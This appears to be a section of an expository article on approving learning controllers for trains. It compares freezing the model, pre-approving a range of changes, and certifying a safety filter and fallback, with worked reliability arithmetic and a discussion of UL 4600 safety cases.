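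ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, applies across industries. It sorts AI technology into three groups: technology that existing safety standards are enough to assure, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It also sorts uses by how closely the AI affects a safety function, from a learner that performs the function itself to one that strict separation prevents from affecting it.

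Learning controllers differ so much on these two scales that a single answer for all of them would be a mistake. A one-parameter stopping controller above an independent ATP system is fairly easy to assure and has little influence on safety. A neural network that sets the brakes on a driverless train is hard to assure and has a large influence on safety. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to set them.

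### Freeze the model, approve a range, or assure the filter

Regulators and engineers have taken three positions on how to approve a controller that could learn.

One option is to **freeze the model**. EASA's guidance takes this position, as does the safe.trAIn project in practice. Adelard's report for Britain's nuclear regulator raises doubts about assuring continuous learning and comes close to the same position. The best argument for freezing is that evidence applies only to the version that produced it. With a frozen model, engineers know which version they tested, investigators know which one was running during an accident, and existing change control works without reinterpretation. The drawback is that the model becomes outdated. If reassessment takes a year, a frozen controller may spend most of its life in conditions that its developers did not test.

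Some rules let an assessor approve a range of changes in advance. Article 43(4) of the AI Act is the clearest example in law. Supporters of this approach can argue that the assessor still examines everything the controller might become, but does so once instead of every night. However, the range can be too large to test in full. A braking distance that can vary by half a metre either way, tested every 10 centimetres, has 11 settings. Ten such parameters have about 26 billion combinations, which would take about 820 years to test at one per second.

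Engineers can shorten testing by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. Walter and Hegemann recommend this for their inspection system's operating conditions, because case studies have traced many failures to one factor or a combination of two. For ten parameters with 11 settings each, as few as 121 well-chosen tests cover every pair. But a neural network's parameters act together in large numbers, so there is little reason to expect its failures to follow this pattern. Advance approval suits learners with a few parameters that engineers understand. A developer can also get advance approval for a larger model by letting the learner choose only among complete versions that engineers have already tested.

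**Designers can assure the filter and the fallback and leave the learner uncertified.** The ERTMS Users Group's principles for automatic driving, the Simplex architecture and the provision on outside barriers in Regulation 402/2013 all follow this logic. The best argument for it is that engineers only have to verify a small program that never changes, however complex the learner is.

Engineers should still measure how often an uncertified learner issues unsafe commands. Suppose a failure could kill many people, so the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and the filter misses one unsafe command in 100,000. The learner may then issue an unsafe command at most once in 10,000 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need 30,000 hours without an unsafe command to show with 95 per cent confidence that the learner meets this limit. A fleet of 1,000 trains collects those hours in about two days, and a metro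 with 100 trains in about 22. Without the filter, the learner itself would have to meet the 10⁻⁹ limit, and the larger fleet would need 600 years to show that it did.

The filter turns an impossible demonstration into one that takes days or weeks, which is a strong argument for using it. The argument holds only if the filter's failures are independent of the learner's and the filter covers the hazard in question. A filter for speed and distance, for example, does not prevent deadlock. By the same calculation, a large metro could support an update about once a month, but not every night.

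The positions are compatible, and a sensible design would probably use all of them in different places. The filter and the fallback would stay frozen. The learner would work within an approved range where engineers can define one, and the railway would measure how often the learner triggers the filter. The case for freezing the learner is strongest where no independent barrier exists, because any mistake it makes then affects the train directly.

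### A safety case for an autonomous train

A standard that lists approved techniques is hard to apply to a technology for which none have been approved. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, instead requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but leaves the choice of techniques largely to the developer.

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022) separated the technologies that developers could already certify under existing railway standards from those they could not, such as AI-based perception. They then designed an autonomous train controller as a thought experiment and evaluated it against UL 4600. They concluded that assessors could certify autonomous freight trains and metros of this design on that basis.

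That is encouraging for AI on trains, but the people who proposed the design evaluated it themselves, and only on paper. No railway authority took part as an approver. The evaluation covered whether a train can perceive and react safely, but not whether it may keep learning. A flexible standard also relies more on the assessor's judgement, because when the developer chooses the arguments, the assessor has to notice which ones are missing.

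### Updating the safety case from operating data

UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) had proposed something similar in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. They argued that a safety case becomes outdated as a system and its surroundings change, so developers should link its claims to operating data to revise it throughout the system's life.

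For a learning stopping controller, the links might look like this.

| Claim | Measurement that would contradict it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 0.7 m/s² | A full brake application that delivers less | Assume longer stopping distances until engineers find the cause |
| The braking distance stays within half a metre of the tested value | The learned value after each update | Reject the update |
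| The learner issues an unsafe command less than once in 10,000 hours | The number of times the filter intervenes | Stop learning and restore the accepted version |
| The fallback takes over within 2.5 seconds | The time of each practice switchover | Withdraw the learner until engineers fix the delay |

Under Regulation 402/2013, the railway operator or infrastructure manager must continue to maintain the *hazard record* after a system enters service. This record lists the hazards, the measures against them, and the assumptions behind the assessment. An operator could attach a measurement to each assumption without a change in the law.

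Updates to a safety case need the same protection against a run of dry-weather data as the filter's settings do. Software can withdraw a claim or tighten a limit by itself, but an engineer and an assessor should have to approve any change that gives the learner more freedom.
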